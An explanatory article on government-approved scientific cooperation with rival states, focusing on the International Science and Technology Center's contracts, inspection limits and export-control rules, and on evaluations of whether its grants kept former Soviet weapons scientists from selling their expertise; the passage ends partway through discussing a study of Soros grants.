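# Authorised scientific cooperation with rival states on dual-use research

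## What authorised cooperation with a rival state involves

Authorised cooperation is research with a rival state's scientists that the governments concerned have approved. One government may pay for work in the other's institutes, or scientists from both sides may work on a shared problem. Much of this research is dual-use, meaning its results, skills or equipment can serve both civilian and military ends. Governments have accepted the risk to keep weapons scientists from selling what they know, to study dangerous diseases and to test methods of arms inspection. AI safety is another reason to cooperate, since an accident with one country's system could harm the other.

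"Sanctioned" here means permitted. Economic sanctions prohibit trade and payments with a country, company or person. In the United States, the Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control administers them. A project can have official approval as research and still need that office's permission before anyone sends money.

The programmes for weapons scientists began with the collapse of the Soviet Union. *Nuclear Experts*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, traces the proposal for an international science centre to a meeting in Snezhinsk, in the Urals, on 14 February 1992. The US Secretary of State, James Baker, was visiting a nuclear weapons laboratory that had never before admitted an American. According to the Los Angeles Times report *Former Soviet Nuclear Lab Seeks U.S. Aid*, top pay there was about 1,500 roubles a month, less than $15 at the tourist exchange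 rate. Baker told about 100 scientists that the United States and Germany wanted to give them peaceful work so that they would not sell their knowledge to Libya, Iran or similar states. The laboratory's scientific director, Yevgeny Avrorin, asked for projects in fibre optics, medical uses of radiation and industrial diamonds made with controlled explosions, rather than salaries for doing nothing. The policy of moving weapons scientists into civilian work, so that they neither sell their skills nor use them on weapons, is called redirection.

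It is hard to say how large the danger was. The deputy director, Vladislav Nikitin, told reporters that nobody had left the laboratory and that he knew of no job offers from abroad. He thought American talk of a "brain drain" was giving people the idea of leaving. He had an interest in defending his institute, but later figures fit his account fairly well. The National Research Council's *Emigration of Scientists and Engineers* (1996) cites Russian statistics showing that, of some 35,000 people who emigrated in the second half of 1992, only 67 held a candidate degree, roughly a PhD, and 7 held the higher doctorate. Far more scientists left for banks and trading firms inside Russia. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that some lower-level nuclear scientists had gone abroad, mostly to China, which already had the bomb, while the people who could design one from memory had stayed. It also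 reported that the plan Baker had urgently launched had not yet created any scientific jobs.

Low emigration does not show that the fear was unfounded, because a weapons programme may need only a handful of specialists, and a specialist can sell advice without moving. Nobody knew how many people posed a risk, either. The National Research Council gives estimates of 10,000 to 20,000 core weapons specialists in Russia and another 40,000 to 50,000 people with knowledge of interest to potential buyers. Those figures came from the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC), which the United States, Russia, Japan and the European Community set up in response to the problem, but in 1995 ISTC officials put the core at 3,000. If few scientists sold their skills, that could be because the aid worked or because they would have stayed anyway. In testimony in 2000, the General Accounting Office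 (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, conceded that the government might never know how far its aid reduced any desire to sell.

### Four questions for any arrangement

An agreement to cooperate with a rival state has to settle who may take part, what work the contract allows, what the government, laboratory or company paying for the work can check, and what happens if someone breaks the terms. American aid to Russia in the 1990s shows why none of these questions has an obvious answer.

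Eligibility depends on the purpose of the cooperation. According to NTI's profile *International Science and Technology Center (ISTC)*, the ISTC's main aim was to give weapons scientists the chance to turn to peaceful work. The United States therefore required 60 per cent of the staff on a project to have weapons experience, as the National Research Council's *The ISTC After Two Years* (1996) reports. Ordinary security screening treats such experience as a reason to exclude someone. Scientists therefore have reason to exaggerate their weapons work when they apply for a redirection grant, but to hide it when they apply for a place in a foreign laboratory.

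Permitted work is difficult to define because a ban on weapons research does not settle the dual-use cases. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) describes the American rule. The United States would not fund a project that advanced Russian weapons technology, but it could consider one that put existing weapons technology to civilian use and gave the right scientists meaningful employment. On that basis it supported the development of a commercial streak camera, an instrument for recording extremely brief events. Streak cameras are also relevant to nuclear testing, and American reviewers examined the project's dual-use potential before it went ahead. The rule depends on distinguishing between applying existing knowledge and adding to it, but a development project is likely to do some of both.

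How much a funding party can check depends partly on how much access the host state allows to the institutes where the work takes place. The National Research Council's *Introduction and Background* (1996) recounts that when the ISTC agreement came before the Russian parliament, opponents objected that its monitoring and auditing terms gave foreigners access to highly sensitive facilities, and that diplomatic status for the centre's staff amounted to a licence to spy. An inspection thorough enough to reassure the funder may reveal more than the host is willing to disclose. By 1995 the centre also had too few staff to make the quarterly project visits it wanted, and monitored projects only intermittently.

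The clearest early example of a response to a breach comes from a US project to help Russia design and equip a store at Mayak for material from dismantled warheads. *Weapons of Mass Destruction* recounts that American officials learned in September 1994 that the Russians had changed the design on their own, which made about 30 per cent of the American design work irrelevant. Washington froze deliveries of construction equipment, and Russia's reluctance to allow a radiation survey of the site delayed them further. The Defense Department released the equipment in March 1995, once it was satisfied with the design and Russia had agreed to schedule the survey. Withholding deliveries worked because Russia wanted the store and most of the equipment had yet to arrive. A funder cannot apply this pressure once it has handed over everything of value, and in research that is often knowledge, which cannot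 be taken back.

### Declared and undeclared work

Verification means using evidence to check that a party is doing what it declared. Much of this is manageable for a research contract, because the contract lists people, tasks, equipment and dates that inspectors can compare with what they find. For example, if the work plan schedules a prototype for June, they can check whether it exists by then.

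Showing that nobody is doing undeclared work is a different task, because the inspector has to rule out activity that appears on no list, in buildings the contract does not mention, and during hours nobody has agreed to account for. Even many satisfactory visits to the declared laboratory provide very little evidence about work elsewhere.

The ISTC faced this problem in its first year. American programme material had often described the grant recipients as "former" weapons scientists. GAO's auditors found that many were still employed by institutes engaged in weapons work, and that some spent as little as 10 per cent of their time on the centre's projects. Officials tracked those hours but could not monitor the rest. They doubted that most of the scientists were working on anything else, and explained that people kept their institute posts for the social benefits, which the centre did not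 provide. That is plausible given the state of the institutes, but the officials had not verified it.

At Arzamas-16, one of the main Russian nuclear weapons laboratories, about 50 ISTC projects supported about 1,200 scientists for roughly half their time, according to the National Research Council. Even perfect monitoring of those projects would have missed the other half of these scientists' time and the work of the rest of the laboratory's staff of about 20,000.

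GAO never wrote that American money was paying for Russian weapons research, although several American newspapers took a draft of its report to imply this. The National Research Council's committee, which visited 13 institutes and met about 100 scientists, found no evidence that ISTC funds supported military work. Both findings can be true, since GAO's concerns how scientists might use their own hours and the committee's concerns where the centre's money went. ISTC officials added that their aim had been to make scientists less likely to sell their skills abroad, never to stop all weapons work in Russia. The unmonitored hours were a tolerable gap given that aim, but would have defeated a programme meant to hold back Russian weapons development.

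### Fungibility

If a foreign government pays for an institute's civilian research, the host state can also spend the money it saves on weapons. Economists call this property of money fungibility. It can have this effect even when every invoice is genuine and every task is complete, unlike diversion, in which somebody breaks the contract by using project funds or equipment for a forbidden purpose.

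The ISTC designed its payments to prevent diversion. It paid scientists directly each quarter, bought the equipment itself, and held back the institute's overhead, at most 10 per cent, until the project ended successfully. These measures could not stop a director from adjusting the rest of a grantee's income. The National Research Council noted that directors might reallocate a researcher's other salary and research funds to keep pay roughly equal among the staff. This would have the same effect on the budget whatever the director's motive.

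A foreign grant frees a host state's money only if the state would otherwise have funded some of the work. Suppose a state would have spent $30,000 on a civilian project, and a foreign funder now pays $100,000 for it. The grant frees at most $30,000, because the other $70,000 pays for work the state would not have funded.

Russia in the mid-1990s was probably close to that last case. Many institutes received only 25 to 50 per cent of their 1980 budgets, salaries went unpaid for months, and a mid-level researcher earned about $100 a month. A state that is not paying its physicists has little physics money to move elsewhere. The same grant to a rival with a well-funded research system could free money for other uses, because the host could easily have paid for the work itself.

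Even if a grant frees no cash for a weapons institute, it may help the institute by keeping together a team that would otherwise have left for commercial work. This is the more serious version of a complaint made in Congress at the time, that money for Russia was assisting its future military capabilities. Supporters of the aid called it "defense by other means". Their case was that a few more competent people in Russia's laboratories would change little, because the country already had so many warheads that, by GAO's account, it might dismantle as many as 24,000, whereas one such person might change a great deal in a country without a bomb. That seems right for 1992, but the argument does not apply to a rival whose own progress is the main danger.

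### Export controls on knowledge

Even when both governments favour cooperation, the participants have to know what they may tell one another. In the United States, the main rules for dual-use technology are the Export Administration Regulations, administered by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS's *Part 734*, in the text current to August 2026, defines an export as either a shipment or transmission out of the country or the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside it, which is usually called a "deemed export". Release can happen in conversation, in writing, or by letting someone look at equipment closely enough to learn how it works. Under these rules, for example, an engineer in California who explains a controlled process to a visiting Chinese colleague has exported it to China.

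The recipient's nationality determines which country a release of technology counts as an export to. The Commerce Department considers only the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. The State Department's rule for military technical data counts every country where the person holds or has ever held either, according to JD Supra. A Russian-born physicist who is now a Canadian citizen is therefore treated as Canadian under the first rule and as both Canadian and Russian under the second. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports*, the deemed export rule does not apply to US citizens, US permanent residents or certain protected persons, such as refugees. Whether a release requires a licence depends on the technology, the recipient's nationality and institution, and the intended use.

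Most university research is exempt from these rules as fundamental research. This is research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, and for which they have accepted no proprietary or national security restrictions. The idea goes back to NSDD-189, a Reagan administration directive that the products of such research should remain unrestricted as far as possible. Information that is already public is also exempt.

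The exemption covers the results of research but not its inputs, so a controlled design that a company lends to a joint project stays controlled even if the resulting paper is published openly. A sponsor may review a manuscript to protect its patents or to check that it doesn't reveal the sponsor's confidential information. But if the researchers accept a restriction on publishing their results, the exemption lapses until the restriction ends. This is a problem for authorised cooperation, because a nervous government will often want a say over publication, and taking one may bring the project back under the licensing rules.

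The exemption assumes that openness benefits the United States more than its rivals, an assumption now being questioned. Mondaq's *Fundamental Research, National Security, And The Quiet Shift Facing Universities* describes growing official concern about Chinese recruitment of researchers and illicit technology transfer, and warns universities that the exemption may narrow for higher-risk projects or collaborators. The text of the exemption has not changed since 2016.

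The rules on AI hardware and models have changed faster. An interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 rescinded the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule and with it the control on model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI system (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). The interim rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre worldwide that provides more than a set amount of remote computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or certain other countries. The general provisions on releasing technology and source code never depended on the model-weights control.

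A partner's ownership may soon matter as well. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that face special export restrictions. In September 2025 it adopted a rule extending those restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties together own at least half, for example through stakes of 30 and 20 per cent. BIS then suspended the rule, and according to the National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* the suspension now runs until 10 January 2027, the date to which Washington and Beijing have extended their trade truce. When it ends, a Chinese research partner that previously needed no licence could need one, even if its work has not changed.

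## The contract used by the International Science and Technology Center

A treaty between governments created the ISTC, and each of its projects has its own contract. The United States, Japan, Russia and the European Communities, which acted as a single party, signed the treaty in Moscow on 27 November 1992. The National Research Council's *Agreement Establishing an International Science and Technology Center* (1996) gives the full text. The centre's role was to develop, approve, finance and monitor civilian research, mainly at institutes in Russia and in any other former Soviet states that wanted to take part.

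Russia, the United States, Japan and the Europeans each had one vote on a governing board that took most decisions by consensus. Projects instead needed the host state's written consent and then the approval of every party on the board except the former Soviet states. Russia could therefore stop a project at a Russian institute by withholding its consent, but it had no vote on one in Armenia. The United States, Japan and the Europeans could each veto a project that one of the others had offered to pay for.

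Before a project received money, the host state had to agree in writing to give inspectors access. The state and the institute both promised to let the centre examine the project's activities, materials and spending on site, and to open the records. A government that funded a project had the same rights, exercised through the centre. If the centre or the funder found that an institute had broken the terms, either could end the project after giving the board its reasons.

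The treaty was weaker on disputes between the governments. They promised only to consult one another, with no court or arbitrator to decide the matter. Any party could withdraw on six months' notice.

### From proposal to audit

In a hypothetical case, a Russian nuclear institute wants $480,000 to turn a radiation detector into a hospital instrument over two years, and an American government laboratory is willing to pay. The National Research Council's *Statute of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996) contains the rules for handling such a proposal, which the governing board adopted on 17 March 1994.

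The institute sends its proposal to the centre's executive director. The proposal must name the project manager, explain the purpose, place, participants, length and cost of the work, and give assurances about monitoring and auditing. The director asks the Russian government for its consent, which is required before the proposal can go to the board for approval. If the government does not answer within 30 days, the director tells the board, but the silence does not count as consent.

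Meanwhile, the director has five days to send the proposal to a scientific advisory committee. Its members have 30 days to assess whether the work is worth doing and whether the proposed team can do it in the time allowed, and each may obtain up to three outside reviews. Within 45 days of submission, the director either forwards the proposal to the board or discusses changes with the institute. The board then normally has at least 45 days before it decides. A proposal that uses all this time waits three months, and may wait longer because the board only has to meet four times a year. At one early meeting, the board approved 31 projects worth $18.4 million, according to CORDIS's *Approval of ISTC projects*, or about $590,000 each.

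After approval, the centre, the institute and the laboratory sign a binding project agreement before any work starts. Its main annex is the work plan, which lists the tasks, dates, places, people, equipment and payments. The institute reports every three months, and the centre pays once the laboratory has accepted the report. Inspectors may visit during the project, and auditors may examine the accounts during the project and for some years afterwards to check that the contract allowed each cost. Audit results go to the institute, the centre and every government on the board, so Russia also received them under the original membership.

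The ISTC still works in roughly this way, though its host governments now give their consent later. It is based in Kazakhstan and operates under a continuation agreement that governments signed in Astana in December 2015 (ISTC, 2015). The ISTC's *Call for Joint Research Proposals* (2026) offers up to $250,000 for up to 36 months to teams from Central Asia and the Caucasus working with Japanese partners. Scientists review the full proposals first, and only the shortlisted teams need a letter from their governments, which the centre expects around November 2026. The board should decide in December. Host officials therefore see a finished plan, but reviewers may spend months on a proposal that the host then refuses. The centre still requires quarterly technical reports and financial statements, but the call is for research on energy, biological and water security and no longer aims to redirect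 weapons scientists.

### What the 1999 contract controls

The Department of Energy's *Model Project Agreement for Partner Projects* (1999), a template for the department's national laboratories, sets out a complete contract of this kind. A "partner" is an outside organisation, approved by the governing board, that pays for a particular project through the centre. In an ordinary ISTC project, one or more member governments paid, and only the centre and the institute signed the contract. In a partner project, the partner laboratory signs as a third party and has more say over the work.

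#### Use of the results

The contract allows the results to be used only for peaceful purposes. If the Russian institute used the improved detector in weapons work, the laboratory could end the contract for default and demand its money back. The restriction still applies after the project ends.

Nobody is responsible for checking whether the institute obeys the contract's peaceful-use requirement. Inspectors look at project work while it is under way and auditors look at project records afterwards, so neither would learn that a weapons designer at the same institute had read the final report. The contract also does not define "peaceful purposes". A detector that border guards use to look for smuggled uranium seems peaceful, but the same detector on a military vehicle is harder to classify.

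An annex to the contract gives the US government the right to use project data "in any manner and for any purpose", which would include weapons. But the main text prevails wherever an annex conflicts with it, so the limit to peaceful purposes should apply to American use as well. Ordinary projects had less explicit protection. The treaty confined the centre to projects for peaceful purposes, but the statute's list of terms required in every project agreement includes no limit on the use of results.

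#### Sensitive information

None of the three signatories may transfer sensitive information if international non-proliferation rules prohibit it. Ordinary projects carried the same ban, and the statute specifically mentions information about special nuclear materials, such as plutonium. The ban guards against the risk that an institute keen to prove its progress could accidentally report something that would help a third country build a weapon.

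The institute has to make most of the decisions about what it can disclose, because only its own staff know what a result is based on and what they have left out. The ban also restricts the evidence that the laboratory can ask for. If the detector relies on a method from warhead testing, the institute may be unable to show how it works without breaking the ban, in which case the laboratory has to judge the detector by its performance.

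A separate provision on ordinary confidentiality bars the institute and the centre from showing any part of a report to anyone else without the laboratory's written approval. Authors must submit papers 60 days before publication so that the laboratory can protect any patents, and the laboratory can delay publication by up to another 100 days, or longer if both sides agree. An American funder copying these terms today would have to check whether the power to withhold approval would disqualify the project from its exemption from the export rules.

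#### Approval of key staff

The laboratory and the centre approve a list of key staff, who are the project's former weapons specialists. The institute may not replace, reassign or remove any of them without written consent from both. Without this clause, an institute could win a contract by naming its best-known bomb designers and then give the work to their assistants. If the laboratory and the centre disagree about a person, the laboratory decides.

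However, the institute writes the list. The work plan has a column for each specialist's previous area of weapons expertise, which the institute is instructed to give "as accurately as possible", but the contract contains no procedure for checking the entries. The contract also allows the institute and the centre to change the other staff without asking the laboratory.

The institute also needs written agreement from the laboratory and the centre to bring in another institute after work begins, or to hire a subcontractor at any stage. Any organisation it adds must accept the same obligations. This stops the institute from openly handing part of the project to a laboratory that inspectors have no right to enter, although it cannot prevent a scientist from discussing the results with colleagues there.

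#### Payment after each report

The laboratory transfers the full price to the centre soon after the project starts, but the money remains the laboratory's property until the centre pays it out. The institute can therefore be confident that the money exists, and the laboratory does not have to trust the institute with it.

The institute has a month after each quarter to submit its report. The suggested format is three to five pages and covers progress by task, milestones completed, staff time, equipment, travel and delays, with an invoice. Once the laboratory has approved the report in writing, the centre pays the scientists directly, at daily rates fixed in the work plan. The money therefore doesn't pass through the institute, though a director could still adjust a scientist's other pay.

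Payment depends on the laboratory accepting the report, which may honestly state that the work is behind schedule. The laboratory can then decide whether the delay is tolerable. The hours worked are harder for it to judge, because the institute's own project manager certifies them and has an incentive to get the team paid. An inspector can see whether a prototype exists, but not whether a physicist spent 20 days or 30 on it.

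In the invented project, $480,000 over eight quarters is $60,000 a quarter. If the centre has paid $300,000 for five quarters and the laboratory rejects the sixth report, $180,000 remains unpaid. Of this, $60,000 is for work the scientists have already done and $120,000 is for the last two quarters.

| Report rejected | Already paid | Still unpaid |
|---|---|---|
| First | $0 | $480,000 |
| Third | $120,000 | $360,000 |
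| Sixth | $300,000 | $180,000 |
| Eighth | $420,000 | $60,000 |

The threat to withhold money weakens as the project goes on, although there is least to object to at the start and the institute has learned most from the work by the end. A funder could change this by paying more of the price in the later quarters, but the scientists would have less to live on until then. Buying equipment early weakens the threat further. The Department of Energy's *Model Project Agreement for Partner Projects* (2000), written for a sister science centre in Ukraine, allows an equipment advance of up to 10 per cent of the price, which on this project would be $48,000 before any research had begun.

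The contract treats a project as complete only when the laboratory has approved every promised item and the last payment has gone out. The institute submits its draft of the final report within two months of completion. Unless the work plan lists the final report among the promised items, the laboratory may have no money left to withhold if the report is poor.

The institute has limited protection against an unfair refusal. It can submit a claim, which the laboratory must answer within ten days, and then ask the governing board to review the decision. The laboratory must consider the board's views but need not follow them. After that, the dispute goes to a single Belgian arbitrator in Brussels, who applies American law and cannot award the institute more than $100,000. If the laboratory wrongly kept all $180,000, the institute could not recover $80,000 of it through arbitration. In ordinary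 projects, the governing board made the final decision on disputes about termination and repayment.

#### Inspection

The centre's inspectors may enter the places where project work is under way, examine the equipment, data and documents, and talk to the staff. Representatives of the laboratory may also visit, and the centre must share its inspectors' findings with the laboratory on request. The institute must receive at least 20 days' notice and may close off any part of its buildings unrelated to the project. Inspections in closed cities, the restricted towns that housed much of the Soviet weapons complex, follow special procedures that the board adopted.

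The 20 days' notice before an inspection hampers inspectors most when misuse is brief and leaves no records. An institute could return a borrowed instrument to its proper room in an afternoon, and its staff would have time to rehearse their answers. It would be much harder to invent a year of measurements that agreed with the purchase records and the quarterly reports the institute had already sent. The statute allowed a project agreement to set a different notice period, and the Department of Energy contract for Ukraine sets it at ten days.

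Inspections cover only the project, so an inspector who suspects weapons work in a closed room next door has no right to look there. A shorter notice period would not change this. The limit is serious, but the host state would probably not have agreed without it, given the opposition in the Russian parliament.

Foreign collaborators, scientists who took part in ordinary projects without pay from the centre, were another source of information. According to the ISTC's *Role of Foreign Collaborators*, they could review technical reports, verify results with their own methods or equipment, and join monitoring visits if invited. A collaborator who has followed an experiment for a year may notice an implausible result that an accountant would miss. Collaborators are not neutral, though, because they usually want the partnership to continue.

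#### Equipment and records

The centre owns the equipment that it buys for the project or that the laboratory supplies, and lends it to the institute. The institute may use this equipment only for the project and in areas open to inspectors. When the project ends, the institute needs the centre's written permission to use the equipment for anything else. These terms make it difficult to move a new spectrometer permanently into a weapons building, but they cannot stop someone from running an unrelated sample through it one evening unless the machine keeps a log that inspectors read. The institute also still owns any instruments it supplied itself, and its staff keep the skills they have learned.

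The rooms return to normal use as soon as the project ends. After that, auditors depend on documents, which the institute must keep for up to three years. Contracts above $100,000 also give the head of the GAO the right to examine the financial records for three years after the final payment. The statute limited audits of ordinary projects to two years, but required the institute to make staff as well as documents available during that time, so auditors could ask scientists about gaps in the records. A military use of the results that began five years after the project would fall outside both audit periods.

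#### Termination

Any of the three signatories may end the contract on 30 days' notice without giving a reason. An institute could do this to avoid an awkward inspection, but if the centre announced a visit on the day it received the notice, its inspectors could arrive after 20 days, ten days before the contract ended. The duty to keep records and open them to auditors continues after the contract ends.

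The laboratory can also order the institute to stop work for 90 days while it investigates and decides whether to resume or terminate. If the institute has broken the terms, the laboratory gives it a warning and ten days to respond, and may then end the contract at once. The laboratory may also demand repayment, and the centre may ask for the equipment back. Under a similar rule for ordinary projects, an institute that had not complied could be required to return every payment.

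A funder may not recover much of the money. The centre pays salaries directly to the scientists, so the institute, which is often short of money, would have to repay sums it never received. Equipment is easier to recover, if the host state cooperates.

#### Ownership of inventions

Partner projects differed most from ordinary ones in how they allocated rights to inventions. In an ordinary project, the institute held the rights worldwide, and the government that paid received an exclusive licence to exploit the invention commercially in its own territory. The inventors received at least 15 per cent of any royalties. Under the Department of Energy contract, the laboratory can claim the rights in the United States, and the institute can claim them in the former Soviet states. The institute can also claim the rights in other countries unless the two agree otherwise. They split the net income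 from the laboratory's licences equally.

These terms concern money more than security, but they also require the institute to disclose its inventions. It must send the laboratory a full technical account of each one within two months, and its final report must state that it has disclosed them all. An institute has good reason to report a commercial invention, because it may earn royalties, but it has a reason to conceal one that is mainly useful for weapons. The laboratory would have only the institute's statement as evidence that it had disclosed everything.

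### The "10/50" rule

Under the "10/50" rule, the institute must name in its work plan anyone who will spend at least 10 per cent of their time on the project over its whole life, or at least 50 per cent in any one quarter. Former weapons specialists who meet either threshold form the contract's first category, the key staff whom the laboratory approves. Other graduates and support staff who meet a threshold go into separate categories. Everyone else goes into a fourth category, and the plan need not name them.

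The contract defines a year as 220 working days, so a two-year project has 440. A weapons specialist qualifies by working on the project for 44 of those days, and the contract does not cover the other 396. The specialist could spend them teaching, working for a bank or designing warheads, and the project's paperwork would not show which.

The 50 per cent threshold is even lower when measured over the whole project. A quarter has 55 working days, so a specialist who worked 28 days in one quarter and none in the other seven would qualify after spending just over 6 per cent of the two years on the project.

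Even 44 days of contract work could matter to someone on a Russian salary. At a hypothetical $30 a day, a scientist would earn $1,320 over two years, or $55 a month, about half of a mid-level researcher's pay in the mid-1990s. The contract could therefore give scientists a good reason to stay at the institute while taking up only a tenth of their working time.

The rule also determines whom the laboratory can examine. A weapons specialist who worked five days in every quarter, or 40 days out of 440, would fall below both thresholds. The institute would have to record the specialist's name and hours in its own files, which the centre could inspect, but it would not need the laboratory's approval. This saves the parties from arguing over everyone who repairs a pump, but it would also let a specialist who came in for one day to learn a new technique take part without approval.

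One provision does apply beyond the project, allowing the laboratory to end the contract if the institute acts in a way that is obviously contrary to the centre's objectives. Selling weapons expertise to another country would surely count, even if it happened during the 396 days. It is less clear whether weapons work for the Russian government would count, because the centre had never aimed to stop it. In either case, the laboratory would probably have to learn of it from an informant or an intelligence agency, because the institute's reports and the inspections cover only the project.

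## What the science centres achieved and why Russia left

The ISTC has mostly measured its work by money spent and people paid. According to its *Annual Report 2018*, it allocated about $900 million to 2,855 projects between 1994 and 2018. Institutes in Russia received $667 million (74 per cent). Across all countries, $564 million went to participants as personal grants. The centre registered 76,618 participants, 60,942 of them in Russia.

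On the opening page of the same report, the centre claims almost $1.2 billion and more than 4,200 projects, without explaining the difference. The larger sum covers "funded projects and activities", so it may include training and running costs. The centre may also have counted the $296 million from partners twice, since adding it to the $900 million that already includes it gives $1,196 million. The tables look more reliable because their totals by country and by funder agree. Those totals also fit the figures of about 2,760 projects and more than $860 million that the centre supplied in April 2012 for the National Academies' *International Science and Technology Center*.

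The 2012 figures refer to "project participants", which is more accurate than "scientists" because technicians and junior researchers also received grants. The programme most wanted to reach senior weapons scientists, who were a smaller group. By early 2001, the ISTC and its sister centre in Ukraine had employed about 21,000 of them across all funders' projects.

The average Russian participant received about $7,100 over the whole period. In 2001 a senior scientist earned $20 to $22 a day on a project, so $7,100 would pay for about 340 days, or a year and a half of full-time work. This estimate is rough because junior participants earned less and rates changed, but the typical grant probably supported someone for a limited time and did not pay for a new career.

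The change could last only if somebody else employed these people when the grants ended. The partner programme was supposed to help by bringing in companies, but government bodies provided 92 per cent of its money. Companies and other non-governmental partners contributed $24 million, less than 3 per cent of all project funding up to 2018. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996) had already found that the centre was having little success moving institutes towards a market economy. Its committee met one researcher whose laser instrument company had more orders than it could fill, but most institutes offered whatever they could make and expected customers to want it.

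### What the reviewers could observe

GAO's 1995 review pointed out that grant recipients spent some of their hours outside ISTC projects, but judged overall that the centre had made "a good beginning" towards its non-proliferation aims. A year later, the National Research Council concluded that the centre had met its primary objective of offering weapons scientists civilian work.

By March 1996 about 12,500 people were receiving some pay from ISTC grants. The committee had little direct evidence on whether the work had stopped anyone from selling weapons knowledge. It relied largely on conversations with institute directors and grant recipients, who had good reason to speak well of the centre. One scientist told the committee that, unlike many Russian institutions, "the ISTC is not corrupt!" This is useful evidence about how the centre handled money, but it is little help in judging what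 grantees would have done without the centre.

The committee also found on its visits that institutes depended on the centre to different degrees. The centre's grants provided between 10 and 50 per cent of the budget at some institutes, but less than 2 per cent at the Kurchatov Institute, a large nuclear research centre in Moscow. The threat of losing a grant would have mattered much more to the first group. At Arzamas-16, the committee believed that the people on ISTC projects came from weapons work, but admitted that this was hard to verify.

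Foreign collaborators observed the projects less closely than the contract allowed. Many did little more than make one short visit a year, partly because they had to pay for their own travel. Russian scientists complained that Americans who had enthusiastically supported their proposals then contributed almost nothing. The committee still suggested having a collaborator on each project monitor it, because each of the centre's project managers already supervised about 16.

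GAO followed its 1995 review with another report in May 2001, also under the main title *Weapons of Mass Destruction*. By then Congress had appropriated $227 million for the two centres, and the United States had funded 590 projects employing about 9,700 senior scientists.

The State Department worked with the Defense and Energy Departments to choose projects from about 1,000 proposals a year. One group of officials looked for conflicts with American policy, such as an institute's work with Iran. Scientists judged technical merit. Another group looked for military applications, and rejected a proposed rocket for launching several satellites at once because the same technology could launch several warheads. Before the ISTC board met in March 2001, officials reviewed 148 proposals and found that 92 met the American criteria, but had money for only 31.

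This process gave the United States considerable control over the research it paid for, but much less information about the people doing it. The State Department relied on the scientists' own governments to certify their weapons experience, and it did not know how many such scientists there were. The centres estimated that between 30,000 and 75,000 senior weapons scientists were working in Soviet institutes when the country collapsed. The 9,700 on American projects might therefore have been between about an eighth and nearly a third of the total. The State Department told GAO that, based on anecdotal evidence, all the funders together had reached about half.

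#### How much of a scientist's year the centres paid for

GAO also obtained figures from the centres on how long each senior scientist worked on American-funded projects in 2000:

| Days worked in the year | Senior scientists | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 3,156 | 48% |
| 51–100 | 1,773 | 27% |
| 101–150 | 961 | 15% |
| 151–200 | 447 | 7% |
| Over 200 | 207 | 3% |

If the scientists in each band worked about the middle of its range, they averaged roughly 70 days, or a third of the 220-day working year. Some may also have worked on projects for Japan or the European Union, which these figures exclude. Even so, the typical senior scientist had most of the year free for other work. The project agreements did not forbid research for the institute, including nuclear weapons research in Russia.

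The centres did not observe all of those 70 days either. Their staff visited each project at least once, usually for a day, to interview scientists in private, compare timesheets with financial reports and look at results such as prototypes. Otherwise they relied on quarterly reports, frequent informal contact and the opinions of collaborators. GAO examined 35 projects at nine Russian and Ukrainian institutes and found the centres had followed these procedures.

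The Defense Contract Audit Agency, which normally audits Pentagon contractors, carried out another 84 audits for the State Department in 1999 and 2000. Technical experts joined 44 of them and compared the hours claimed with laboratory notebooks and results, which an accountant could not have done alone.

Most of the problems were small. A scientist in Ukraine had charged a project for time he spent in hospital, and paid the money back. Other scientists had claimed more than 220 days in a year, or had copied the budgeted hours onto their timesheets instead of recording the hours they worked. The experts thought many of them had worked longer than they claimed. But at one Russian institute, some scientists on two projects could not produce enough evidence of the work they had charged for. The State Department stopped funding new projects there until the institute resolved the matter.

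These checks provide fairly good evidence that the centres received the research they paid for. The auditors could not tell whether another employer was paying a scientist for the same hours, because they had no right to see the institute's other records. The State Department agreed with GAO's main findings but replied that it would be impractical to follow scientists when they were not working for the centres. It also defended the use of Russian and Ukrainian monitors, most of whom were former weapons scientists. Their background would have helped them recognise doubtful technical claims, though some may have been inspecting the work of old colleagues.

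### Whether the grants changed what scientists did

In *Swords into Market Shares* (2000), Glenn Schweitzer reported that few Russian weapons specialists had sold their secrets. Neither this nor the low emigration figures could show whether the grants had made the difference. Schweitzer had been the ISTC's first executive director, so he knew the institutes well and had a stake in the centre's reputation.

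Emigration figures also did not capture any knowledge that scientists passed on by teaching. Parrish and Robinson (2000) observed that foreign specialists were increasingly coming to former Soviet institutes for training. In July 1998 the Russian government closed a course for Iranian students at the Baltic State Technical University in St Petersburg on national security grounds. A teacher on such a course could pass on missile technology without emigrating or giving up an ISTC grant.

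*Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005) reports on a survey by Deborah Yarsike Ball, who worked at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, and Theodore Gerber, a sociologist at the University of Wisconsin. An earlier summary of the survey, *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, describes a sample of 602 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists. About 20 per cent said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. Scientists who had received Western grants were significantly less likely to say so.

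Twenty per cent of the sample is about 120 people. If the same proportion held among the 30,000 to 75,000 senior weapons scientists, between 6,000 and 15,000 would have considered such a job. Few are known to have taken one, so willingness to consider an offer must be a very poor predictor of accepting it. Most respondents had probably never received an offer, and answering did not commit them to anything. Some who were tempted may also have preferred not to tell an interviewer.

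The lower figure among grant recipients is encouraging, but the survey could not show how much of the difference the grants had caused. Scientists with foreign friends and good English would find it easier to win a Western grant and might have been less interested in working in North Korea anyway, which would make the grants look more effective than they were. The comparison could also understate the effect, because American officials favoured the institutes that worried them most, and grantees there may have started out more willing to go abroad.

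The sample also covered a wider group than bomb designers. A chemist may know enough to help a weapons programme without having worked on one, and could be freer to travel than someone in a closed city. The survey is therefore more informative about scientists with useful knowledge than about the few who could design a weapon from memory.

Ina Ganguli's *Saving Soviet Science* (2017) offers stronger evidence that money changed behaviour, though for a different programme. In 1993 a foundation financed by George Soros gave emergency grants of about $500 each to more than 28,000 scientists in the former Soviet Union. To qualify, they needed a set number of recent articles in leading journals. Ganguli, an economist, compared scientists who had just enough articles with those who fell just short.

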